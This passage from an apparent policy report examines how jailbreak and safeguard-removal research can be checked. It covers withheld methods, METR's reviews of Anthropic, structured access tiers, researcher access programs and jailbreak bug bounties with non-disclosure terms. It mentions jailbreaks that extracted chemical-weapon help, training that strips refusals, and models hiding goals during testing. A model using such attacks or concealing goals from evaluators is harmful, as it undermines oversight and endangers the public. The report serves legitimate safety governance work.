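The illustrative formula for withholding gives a sense of how much value secrecy can lose. Suppose that authors keep a method entirely secret for a year because they think the monthly harm avoided, u, is three times the monthly value lost, c. They are mistaken, and u is really a tenth of c. Rediscovery is slow, at 6% a year. Counting c as one unit, secrecy avoids about 1.2 units of harm and loses 12 units of value. If an outside test revealed the mistake after two months and the authors published at once, secrecy would avoid 0.2 units of harm and lose 2 units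 of value. Giving one competent laboratory early access to run that test would therefore reduce the net loss by about 9 units.

The same error could easily happen with safeguards. A team might find that its method defeats every defence it tries, but not try the one that works. It might also count empty answers as harmful and so overestimate the danger of the altered model. An outsider can test both claims about danger without telling the public how the method works.

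### When the owner of the evidence decides

Companies sometimes let an outside reviewer see evidence that they withhold from everyone else. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses one section of the AI company's internal report of August 2026. The reviewers wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions.

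Another METR report that autumn, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

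In late November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White said the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

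This evidence doesn't explain how to remove safeguards, and a company may have good reasons to keep it private. But the same person cannot easily judge both the public danger and the commercial cost of a disclosure. Participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop worried that companies would use talk of danger to protect trade secrets. An outside reader of Anthropic's letter can't tell how much safety and commercial reasons each contributed.

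METR's table is worth copying, whether or not one agrees with the refusal, because it lets readers see which conclusions rest on missing evidence and trust them less. Papers on removing safeguards could likewise list every withheld item and the claims that depend on it.

### Who decides, and whether anyone can check

In none of these cases did a refused researcher have a published route of appeal to an independent body.

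| Case | Who decides on access | Stated criteria | Replication through the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | MLCommons | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | None reported; a member reviewed the attacks |
| Protein screening | An expert committee, through IBBIS | Identity, affiliation and intended use | None reported |
| H5N1 | Nobody had been chosen | Legitimate need | None; the journals published in full |
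| Botulinum "type H" | The laboratory that found it | No public application rules | No formal scheme; outside laboratories later studied the strain |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic | Agreement with the company | None reported |

Appeals matter because the people who hold a method often have a stake in the result. An author may expect a critic to find fault, and a benchmark's owner may not want a rival to study its scorer. For a journal paper, the editors would be well placed to hear appeals, since they accepted the work on the understanding that qualified people could check it. They could ask for written reasons and have one independent expert reconsider the request, without seeing the restricted material themselves.

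IBBIS's criteria are the clearest, but affiliation would be a poor requirement for research on safeguards because some of the people who find jailbreaks work alone or under a pseudonym. NTI suggests a broader test, in which applicants show some connection to the field and a legitimate reason for access. AI researchers could show this with a record of responsible disclosure. Requiring such a record would still exclude capable newcomers, but admitting people on weaker evidence would increase the risk of leaks.

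Schemes could publish how many requests they received, approved and refused, how long applicants typically waited, and how many studies followed. Readers could then tell whether a scheme works without learning anything about the method. Suppose a scheme approves half of the people with a good reason to apply, and approval takes three months of a twelve-month embargo. Even if the approved researchers lose nothing else, the scheme preserves 0.5 × 9/12, or 37.5%, of the method's value to everyone with a good reason to apply. With a half-life of one month, the harm needed to justify the embargo falls from 8.3 to about 5.2 times the value lost. Approving everyone with a good reason after one month would lower it to about 0.7.

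Some checks don't require handing over a copy. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends secure research environments for the most sensitive biological data. Approved scientists run their code where the data is held and can take out only results that someone has checked for risk. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. MLCommons could let a researcher run a different scorer on its stored responses and take away only the error rates, which would test the weakest part of the benchmark without releasing any prompts.

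Such an environment costs more to build than a download link, and someone has to check the results before they are released. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest putting hidden marks in released material to identify each recipient's copy, so investigators can trace a leak, but they warn that edits can destroy the marks. A short written method would be even harder to trace this way, because a recipient can remember it and explain it in different words.

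## Access programs and research interfaces in operation

A developer can share a hosted model without handing over a copy, which is hard to do with a written method. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can decide what each user may do with the model. AI companies now offer outside researchers free or cheap access, and they give some vetted users models with looser safeguards. Little of this access comes with clear permission to study how safeguards fail.

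### From hosted models to research interfaces

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers offer models through controlled interfaces instead of publishing the weights or keeping the models secret. The interface should limit harmful uses and stop users from bypassing those limits by altering or copying the model. Shevlane argued that researchers could still do much of what a download allows, including further training and studying a model's internal workings, if the developer ran the work for them without handing over the model.

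Shevlane discussed the familiar objection that controlled access concentrates power in developers' hands. It also poses a narrower problem for research on safeguard removal, because the researcher wants to alter the model so that it stops refusing, and the interface exists to prevent that. Somebody therefore has to decide when to make an exception.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what outside researchers would need from a research interface. They examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those used only models their own organisation had built. Academics wrote 18 and mostly used downloadable models. None of the 19 papers on making models behave as intended relied on a hosted interface, and almost three quarters of them involved further training.

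Bucknall and Trager started their search with the publications of five AI organisations, so industry is probably overrepresented in their sample. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since 2023, and academics can now do more without a company's help. But they can't learn about the filters and account monitoring around a closed model by testing an open-weight one.

They recommended research interfaces that show output probabilities, allow further training, keep model versions stable, include groups of related models, and provide more information about how each model was trained. Without that training information, researchers have to guess. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour on the assumption that the developer had trained it with human feedback, then heard from several credible sources that the developer hadn't.

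### What each level of access can show

Deeper access lets a researcher check more claims about a safeguard, but it also makes a leak more damaging.

| Access | What a researcher can check | What the developer can log or block | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Whether the model refuses given requests and whether known jailbreaks work | Every prompt and response; whole accounts | Harmful answers, working jailbreaks, and responses for training an imitation |
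| Output probabilities | How likely a refusal is, even when every sampled reply is one | The same, plus how many probabilities each query returns | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Further training through an interface | Whether refusals survive the training that the developer allows | The training data, the trained model and all later use of it | The researcher's data, and harmful answers from the trained model |
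| Internal activations computed remotely | Whether the model registers a request as harmful before it answers | The analysis code and the results that leave the server | Design details and, at worst, some of the weights |
| Weights in a secure facility | Whether any method that the researchers try removes the safeguard | Who enters, and what they bring in and take out | The weights themselves |

A researcher with only text access can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it holds. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests all produce refusals. The true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). Attackers don't pick requests at random, so they could succeed much more often than that. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that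 a model that conceals a goal during testing leaves the same record of responses as a model with no hidden goal.

Text access is much more informative if the developer also provides a version without refusal training and lets researchers switch off the filters. Suppose a product answers 1% of harmful requests, and the same model answers 10% with its filters off. The filters are blocking nine in ten of the harmful requests the model would otherwise answer. If the developer later publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters, so the 10% rate is the relevant one for judging that release.

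Output probabilities help with rare failures. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability that a reply opens with a particular phrase of k tokens is

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

where each term also depends on the prompt. Suppose a model opens its reply to some harmful request with a stock refusal phrase 99.9% of the time, and an update lowers this to 99%. A researcher who samples 100 replies from the updated model has a 37% chance of seeing that phrase in all of them (0.99^100), and so of missing the change. With output probabilities, one query to each version reveals it. The measure has a blind spot, since a model can refuse in other words, or open with an apology and then help anyway.

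In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outsiders can also use output probabilities to infer a model's size and design. This is more of a commercial risk than a public danger.

Further training through an interface is the most direct way to test whether a hosted model's refusals are durable. In tests, researchers have misused such interfaces to remove safeguards, so developers need to screen the users, the training data and the resulting models. This screening makes the results harder to interpret, because if the refusals survive, a skeptic can't tell whether the safeguard withstood the training or the developer quietly dropped the examples that mattered. The developer could settle this by telling trusted researchers what it dropped, or by training a copy for them without the screening. Either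 way, the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can delete it after the experiment.

The researcher also cannot keep the method from the developer, who can learn it by reading the training data. This is no loss if the researcher meant to report the finding anyway. But if a critic wants an independent team to confirm the result first, the developer may fix the flaw before the team can do so.

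Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to detect from them whether the model represents a request as harmful. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusing dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the answer began. The text of the answer would have shown only that the model complied. The activations suggest that its safety training worked until the signal dropped, which calls for a different fix than if the model had never represented the request as harmful.

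Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal that would let researchers use a model's activations without seeing them. The researcher writes the analysis for a mock version of the system, then the developer runs it on the real one and returns only the result. Their interviewees disagreed about how much this kind of arrangement would protect. One thought researchers could map some of a model's structure without learning the actual numbers, while another expected the arrangement to reveal the number and size of the model's components.

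Researchers who have the weights in a secure facility can try any method of removing a safeguard, as Qi's team did in its retests of published safeguards. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use for sensitive inspections, such as screening visitors, escorting them, and banning outside devices from wireless networks. They write that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. A facility would be most useful just before an open-weight release, because outsiders could attack the safeguards while the developer could still change its plans.

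### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't define that access in practical terms. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched them to three standards that the Code mentions.

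| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Text, including versions without refusal training and with filters off | Adds further training, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full access to activations and filters, and custom training objectives |
| Information | Risky topics in the training data, how the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | Adds full internal test reports, filter thresholds and safety training data |
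| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Much more capable models, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 includes a version of the model without refusals, so evaluators don't have to remove refusals themselves to test what the model could do without them. To find out how easily someone else could remove them, evaluators need the further training in AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider especially valuable for models that users can modify. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, or to let customers train it, should therefore offer at least AL2, even for a minor update.

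Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. That access falls short of the proposal's AL1. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about what companies provide. The levels apply to evaluators whom a company brings in to assess a model's dangers, so an academic who doubts a published paper gets no access under them.

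### Winning access and being allowed to use it

Academics usually get access through grants of credits or accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens after they receive a grant. It covers 15 schemes, whose public pages Lavinda captured on 19 September 2026. To qualify, a scheme had to offer advanced models or computing power for AI, name academic or nonprofit researchers among its intended users, publish its terms, and be accepting applications or planning another round.

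OpenAI and Anthropic run six of the ten schemes that qualified, a US public agency runs one, and universities or an academic consortium run the other three. Lavinda excluded two general cloud-credit schemes whose pages didn't mention AI and three schemes whose deadlines had passed.

Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions that a researcher couldn't meet alone, but found only three across the ten schemes. Nine schemes stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about how recipients used it or what came of it. In eight or nine, the public terms didn't make clear that a recipient could begin the intended work without further approval from their institution. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it for particular research.

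The count of eight or nine includes every scheme whose terms were merely unclear. Lavinda had an AI model code the schemes twice, and the results matched on this point for only five of the ten. One pass found a confirmed obstacle in one scheme, Anthropic's team plan for scientists, and the other pass found none.

Lavinda also followed a single award, a 25-seat workspace that Lavinda's own lab had received. The university's policy told staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. After 18 days Lavinda had received only an automated ticket, and the university still hadn't answered when the paper came out. One case can't show how common such delays are, and Lavinda was both applicant and author. But a university that takes this long to decide about public data is unlikely to be quicker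 to approve an experiment in removing a model's refusals.

### Do credits permit work on safeguards?

Researchers who study safeguards need permission from the developer as well as their university, and research credits don't include that permission. OpenAI lists misuse and robustness among the topics it wants its credits to support and invites proposals on "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but recipients must still follow its ordinary usage policies. If OpenAI suspends a safety researcher's account by mistake, the researcher has to appeal through its help center.

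Anthropic says explicitly that researchers who study jailbreaks get no exemption from its usage policy under its AI for Science program, and that it will act against any organisation whose prompts exceed its thresholds for violations. The program is mainly for biology and other sciences, so this rule is less surprising than it would be in a program for safety research. Lavinda includes Anthropic's separate External Researcher Access Program, but found that its public terms do not state how long access lasts or how the company measures success.

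A researcher could probably run a small jailbreak test on either company's credits without trouble. But researchers don't know the thresholds for suspension, and a suspension halfway through would ruin the experiment. Legal protection for testers wouldn't by itself restore the account. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends faster appeals for researchers, but preventing the suspension would be better. The company could approve a short plan in advance, listing the type, number and dates of the requests, and attach it to the account so that its monitoring staff know what to expect.

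The credits also don't include deeper levels of access. Anthropic's science program doesn't cover further training or unreleased models, and the company shares those models with only a very limited number of testing partners. The essay *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what company staff can use and what outsiders can use may grow. If it does, outsiders will know least about the safeguards on the most capable models.

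OpenAI's grants are small and slow to arrive. The maximum is $1,000, while the experiment with 230 agent runs outlined earlier would cost about $2,800. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants get their credits four to six weeks after a review ends, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months, by which time a 90-day embargo on a reported flaw would be over. Researchers who can pay for queries themselves don't have to wait.

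### Programs that loosen safeguards

Some companies already run access programs close to what safeguard researchers need, but for other professions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration testing.

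OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, in effect weakening its own model's safeguards, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. It restricts access with stronger identity checks, monitors for misuse and limits the approved uses. Individual users of its most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing. For defenders at the middle access level, OpenAI still blocks requests such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

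The program also shows that a company can vet people in large numbers. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the program was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was far more selective with Project Glasswing, which shares Claude Mythos Preview with defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were getting the model. The smaller group is easier to watch, but it leaves out most of the people who maintain software.

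Neither approach was designed for checking safeguards. OpenAI describes its program as covering tests of computer systems and doesn't mention tests of the model's own refusals. Extending the program to cover them would be fairly simple, because the company already has identity checks, monitoring and a more permissive model for comparison.

Access for biologists is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then allows more detailed answers on sensitive topics while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published in August 2026, says that its Claude Fable models block professional biology queries, and that the company was setting up a program with the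 US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants.

According to Lavinda's data, standard approval under Anthropic's life-sciences verification lasts a year, but approval for high-risk work lasts about six months, so the company must sooner review the people who could do the most harm. A safeguard program could copy this feature.

| Program | Who qualifies | What they get | Scale or limit |
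|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic, research or nonprofit organisations | Credits for public models | Up to $1,000 for 12 months |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers, after scientific review and biosecurity screening | Credits for standard models | Up to $50,000 per project |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Verified heads of academic or nonprofit labs, who can add their staff | Free or discounted accounts | 10,000 seats |
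| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified individuals and teams | Fewer refusals for defensive work | Thousands of people, hundreds of teams |
| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations | Claude Mythos Preview | About 40 organisations |
| OpenAI life-science access | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on sensitive topics | Not stated |
| NAIRR Pilot | Academic or nonprofit researchers | Computing power | Duration not stated |

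The NAIRR Pilot, the US government's trial of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, may suit work on safeguard removal better than any of the companies' programs. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on publicly funded computers doesn't need the developer's permission or risk losing an account with the developer. The researcher must still follow the university's and the agency's rules, and can't study closed models this way.

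### Who gets in and who decides

Access programs can favour researchers who are already well placed. Five of Lavinda's ten schemes accept only certain types of institution. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that structured access could entrench existing inequalities in AI research and suggests that NAIRR develop a standard procedure for granting it. Lavinda's case suggests that an established review process is a less visible advantage, because it lets a university use an award quickly. Elsewhere, the first applicant has to find out whether such a process exists.

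The bias toward well-known institutions varies by program. OpenAI's researcher program gives priority to people with limited money and institutional support, and its cybersecurity program verifies individuals, which would suit jailbreak researchers who work alone. Bucknall and Trager suggest reserving the most sensitive access for researchers who have earned more trust and giving a larger group more limited access. A newcomer could then start with text access under an approved plan and qualify to train the model further after reporting a few results responsibly. Researchers at well-known universities would still have an advantage, but others would have a way to catch up.

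A harder problem is that developers choose who tests them. Anthropic selects the recipients of its science credits "in its sole discretion" and doesn't reply individually to applicants it turns down. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its own research priorities. These rules aren't evidence that either company has rejected someone for being critical. But a rejected critic couldn't prove that was the reason, and readers who see only the results of approved projects can't tell which projects were rejected.

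Most proposed solutions would give decisions about access to a more independent body. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board that is independent of the company's own research, or a separate intermediary between developers and researchers. Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggests that a neutral third party decide who gets special researcher logins. Mozilla wants policymakers to create an independently run program, and Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators or a standards body set the conditions for access.

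A company-appointed board would know the systems well but might not convince skeptics. An outside body would be more credible, but it would need staff who understand the security risks, and someone would have to pay them. The company and an outside body could split the work. The outside body would judge whether a project is worthwhile and hear appeals. The company could refuse a project only on security grounds, which it would explain to that body in confidence.

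### When the model goes away

Bucknall and Trager ask developers for stable model versions, as does Mozilla, because nobody can recheck a finding about a hosted model once the company retires it. The pace of releases makes the request urgent. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April 2026 and GPT-5.5-Cyber about three weeks later, far less time than a journal takes to review a paper.

A hosted product's safeguards include its filters and instructions, which the company can change without renaming the model. To repeat a test of the whole product, a replicator needs both from the day of the original test, as well as the old weights. Companies could save a dated copy of the model with these safeguards and open it only to approved replicators, for perhaps two years after a paper appears. That would take money and staff time, so it may be realistic only for versions that appear in published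 findings.

Program access can also end while the model is still available. OpenAI's credits expire after a year and don't transfer between universities, so a researcher who moves to another one mid-project has to apply again.

### Downloads for verified researchers

Letting approved researchers download the weights would solve the problem of retired models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a proposal posted to a research archive in February 2026, recommends ordinary open release for most models. It would let only researchers with verified credentials download advanced models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. It cites dbGaP, a US database of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, a British collection of health data, which already check who receives sensitive data and how recipients protect it.

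This is close to ideal for replication, since researchers would face no thresholds and no monitoring by the developer. But the developer could not stop misuse of the researchers' copies.

A leak would be permanent. If each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any month, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 21% with 20 laboratories and about 91% with 200. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

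Genetic and health databases are an imperfect guide to controlling access to model weights. A leaked patient record harms the patient but is of limited use to most strangers, whereas leaked weights are ready to use and many people want them, so those with access are more tempted to pass them on. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment with a model without receiving the raw weights. A sandbox that allowed further training would be enough for many studies of safeguard removal, and the developer could close it if login details leaked.

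*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, takes a similar approach to closed models. It recommends access that expires, procedures for reporting incidents, and a matrix that relates each kind of access to its security risks. It does not cover open models.

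## Reporting to developers before publication

Coordinated disclosure controls when different people learn about a flaw in a model, while access programs control who can use the model. Software companies have used coordinated disclosure for decades, but most AI developers have no comparable process for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports but usually require the finders to keep quiet indefinitely.

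### Report, embargo, fix, publication

A researcher first privately sends the developer enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The two agree on an embargo, traditionally a few months, during which the developer confirms the problem and prepares a fix. The researcher can still warn other affected companies in confidence. The researcher publishes once users have the fix or the embargo runs out. Without a time limit, the developer has little reason to hurry.

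A neutral coordinator can run the process when many companies need the fix or when the researcher and the developer disagree. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under CERT/CC's system.

Anthropic sets itself similar limits when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out. Its main bounty program sets no such date for publishing the jailbreaks people report.

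Coordinated disclosure works better for hosted AI models than for open-weight ones, because nobody can fix the copies that people run themselves. But companies that run an open-weight model as a service can add filters before the method becomes public, so they are worth warning as well as the developer. An embargo can reasonably end once the main services have had time to respond, because waiting longer won't fix the private copies.

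### When many developers share a weakness

The process is also harder when one method works on several companies' models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. The person who finds the flaw may know of only one or two of those products.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers should tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much its members use the agreement. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors,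 even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

More recipients also make it harder to choose an embargo. Suppose each developer takes 30 days on average to fix a shared flaw, has the same chance of finishing on any given day, and works independently of the others. The chance that all n developers finish within 90 days is

(1 − e^(−90/30))ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 95% chance of fixing a flaw within a 90-day embargo, the chance that all of them finish in time is 77% for five developers and 54% for twelve. With twelve, at least one would therefore still be exposed when the embargo ends nearly half the time. A coordinator could extend the embargo for the slowest company, but the others would have to wait, and someone outside the group would have longer to find the same flaw. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely.

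### Where a jailbreak report can go

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed leading developers' channels for reporting jailbreaks and concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Both reviewers find jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so they know the channels well but would also benefit from better ones.

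| Company | Route for a jailbreak report | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biological risks | Accepted applicants only; confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants only; confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity program for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; publication timed with Anthropic |
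| Google | Feedback tools inside its products | No way to describe the method; no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Outside its bounty program |
| Meta | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave identify | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability disclosure |

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounties for biological and similar risks to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without the company's express consent.

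These terms cover more than the dangerous text. Under OpenAI's wording, a participant would seem to need permission just to publish the finding that a safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither agreement clearly lets a participant warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty it had opened in April 2026 into an ongoing program that takes applications at any time. It also moved the program's focus to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA. The year-round schedule partly meets Barton-Cooper and Gleave's request for programs that run all year, though only accepted applicants can take part and the program covers only biology.

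OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, such as attackers taking control of a user's AI agent. In the March announcement, OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from this bounty and directed people who find them to occasional private campaigns on particular harms. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with fraud, for example, might not be covered by any OpenAI bounty.

SpaceXAI also excludes problems with its models from its bounty and directs them to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. The report included screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have read and acted on the report, but without a further reply, a reporter can't know whether to wait, send more evidence or warn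 somebody else.

### The Fable 5 exception

Anthropic's cybersecurity program for Claude Fable 5 is much closer to traditional disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The drawbacks are that Anthropic doesn't pay for reports and the program covers only one model and one kind of harm.

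The program followed a dispute over Fable 5. The US government cut off access to the model within days of its launch in 2026, reportedly because of an alleged jailbreak that unlocked some of its cyber abilities. Anthropic said in a statement that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of this limited kind that led to a harmful result. Around the start of July, when the government lifted its export controls on the model, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was planning the program and working with other companies on a common way to score jailbreaks.

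Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cybersecurity than about biological weapons, since the biological risk is hardly smaller. The timing supports this explanation, but the two subjects also differ in ways that could justify different rules. In cybersecurity, defenders can use many of the same answers as attackers, and software makers can patch the flaws a model finds. A leaked answer about making a pathogen has far fewer defensive uses. This is a good reason to keep the answer secret, but it doesn't justify permanently withholding the fact that a safeguard failed.

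### One researcher and three companies

Rivasseau, an academic outside the bounty programs, tried to warn developers through the ordinary channels that a jailbreak affected their models. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) includes a log of these attempts.

| Company | What Rivasseau sent | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emails to the user-safety address in April and on 20 May 2026, then messages to individual researchers | No meaningful reply from the address; one researcher answered and promised to circulate a detailed report |
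| OpenAI | A content-report form on 20 May | Replies within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams |
| Google | Two reports on 20 May through Gemini's own reporting tool | No reply |

Rivasseau had written to the address that Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) gives for reports outside the bounty, but got through only by finding researchers' addresses on Anthropic's papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had to rely on personal contacts to draw attention to their findings, which people new to the field don't have. The later Fable 5 program wouldn't have helped, because the Claude models in Rivasseau's paper were Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

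OpenAI's form worked well even though the company's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. One log isn't enough evidence that OpenAI usually answers and Google usually doesn't, and the companies haven't given their own accounts. But Google's silence is consistent with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found when they tried its tools, which gave no acknowledgement and no way to follow a report's progress.

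Rivasseau wrote in the log that the findings would stay private temporarily so that the companies could work on a fix. The paper is now public. The log records neither an end date for the embargo nor whether any company fixed the flaw. A company that doesn't reply can't agree on a date, so a researcher needs another rule for when the embargo starts. Counting from the first documented report would be simple and would give companies a reason to check for reports.

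### Why developers want secrecy

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that a working jailbreak can do harm before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers under an NDA. They also don't think anyone should post a powerful jailbreak on social media while it still works. Harmful answers can remain dangerous even after a fix, because a correct description of how to make a weapon remains accurate.

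Companies also limit who can take part. Anthropic (2025) kept a bounty invite-only to give participants timely feedback. That is a sensible way to manage the workload, but it isn't a reason for participants to stay silent after a fix.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward program because it doesn't consider such a program "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It wants the program to focus on security flaws and abuse, and says people can report bad content inside each product, along with the model used and the context. Google also argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines.

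A reward program works best when a company can confirm one flaw, fix it and pay for it, and jailbreaks often don't fit that pattern. But Google could accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right that fixes take a long time, it has even more reason to want early warning.

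Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also prefer not to acknowledge reports because they fear lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help people sue a developer for negligence. This is plausible, but overwork would also explain a failure to respond, and nothing in the SpaceXAI case favors either explanation.

Strict secrecy can also deter people from reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others may post theirs online. One commenter with relevant interests, discussing OpenAI's biology bounty online, thought an NDA was a lot to ask. We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away, but a company wouldn't know about the reports it never received.

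### What permanent secrecy does to replication

An embargo delays replication, but an NDA with no end date can prevent it altogether. The person who found the flaw can't share the method, so outsiders can't confirm the flaw or check the fix by trying the same method on the changed model.

Asking the company whether the original prompt still works is not enough to check a fix. Even if a jailbreak fails on all 50 harmful requests tested after the fix, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. A tester should also try variations of the prompt, since the company may have blocked only the wording it received, and harmless requests, since the model may now refuse too much. Outsiders cannot run any of these tests without the method.

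If researchers report their best jailbreaks only to confidential programs, the published papers will make safeguards look stronger than they are. A company can truthfully announce that it paid for few serious jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell whether testers found few or the company rated them as less serious than they were. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that although FAR.AI has good contacts with developers, they dispute the severity of its findings and decide on their own when to fix the problems.

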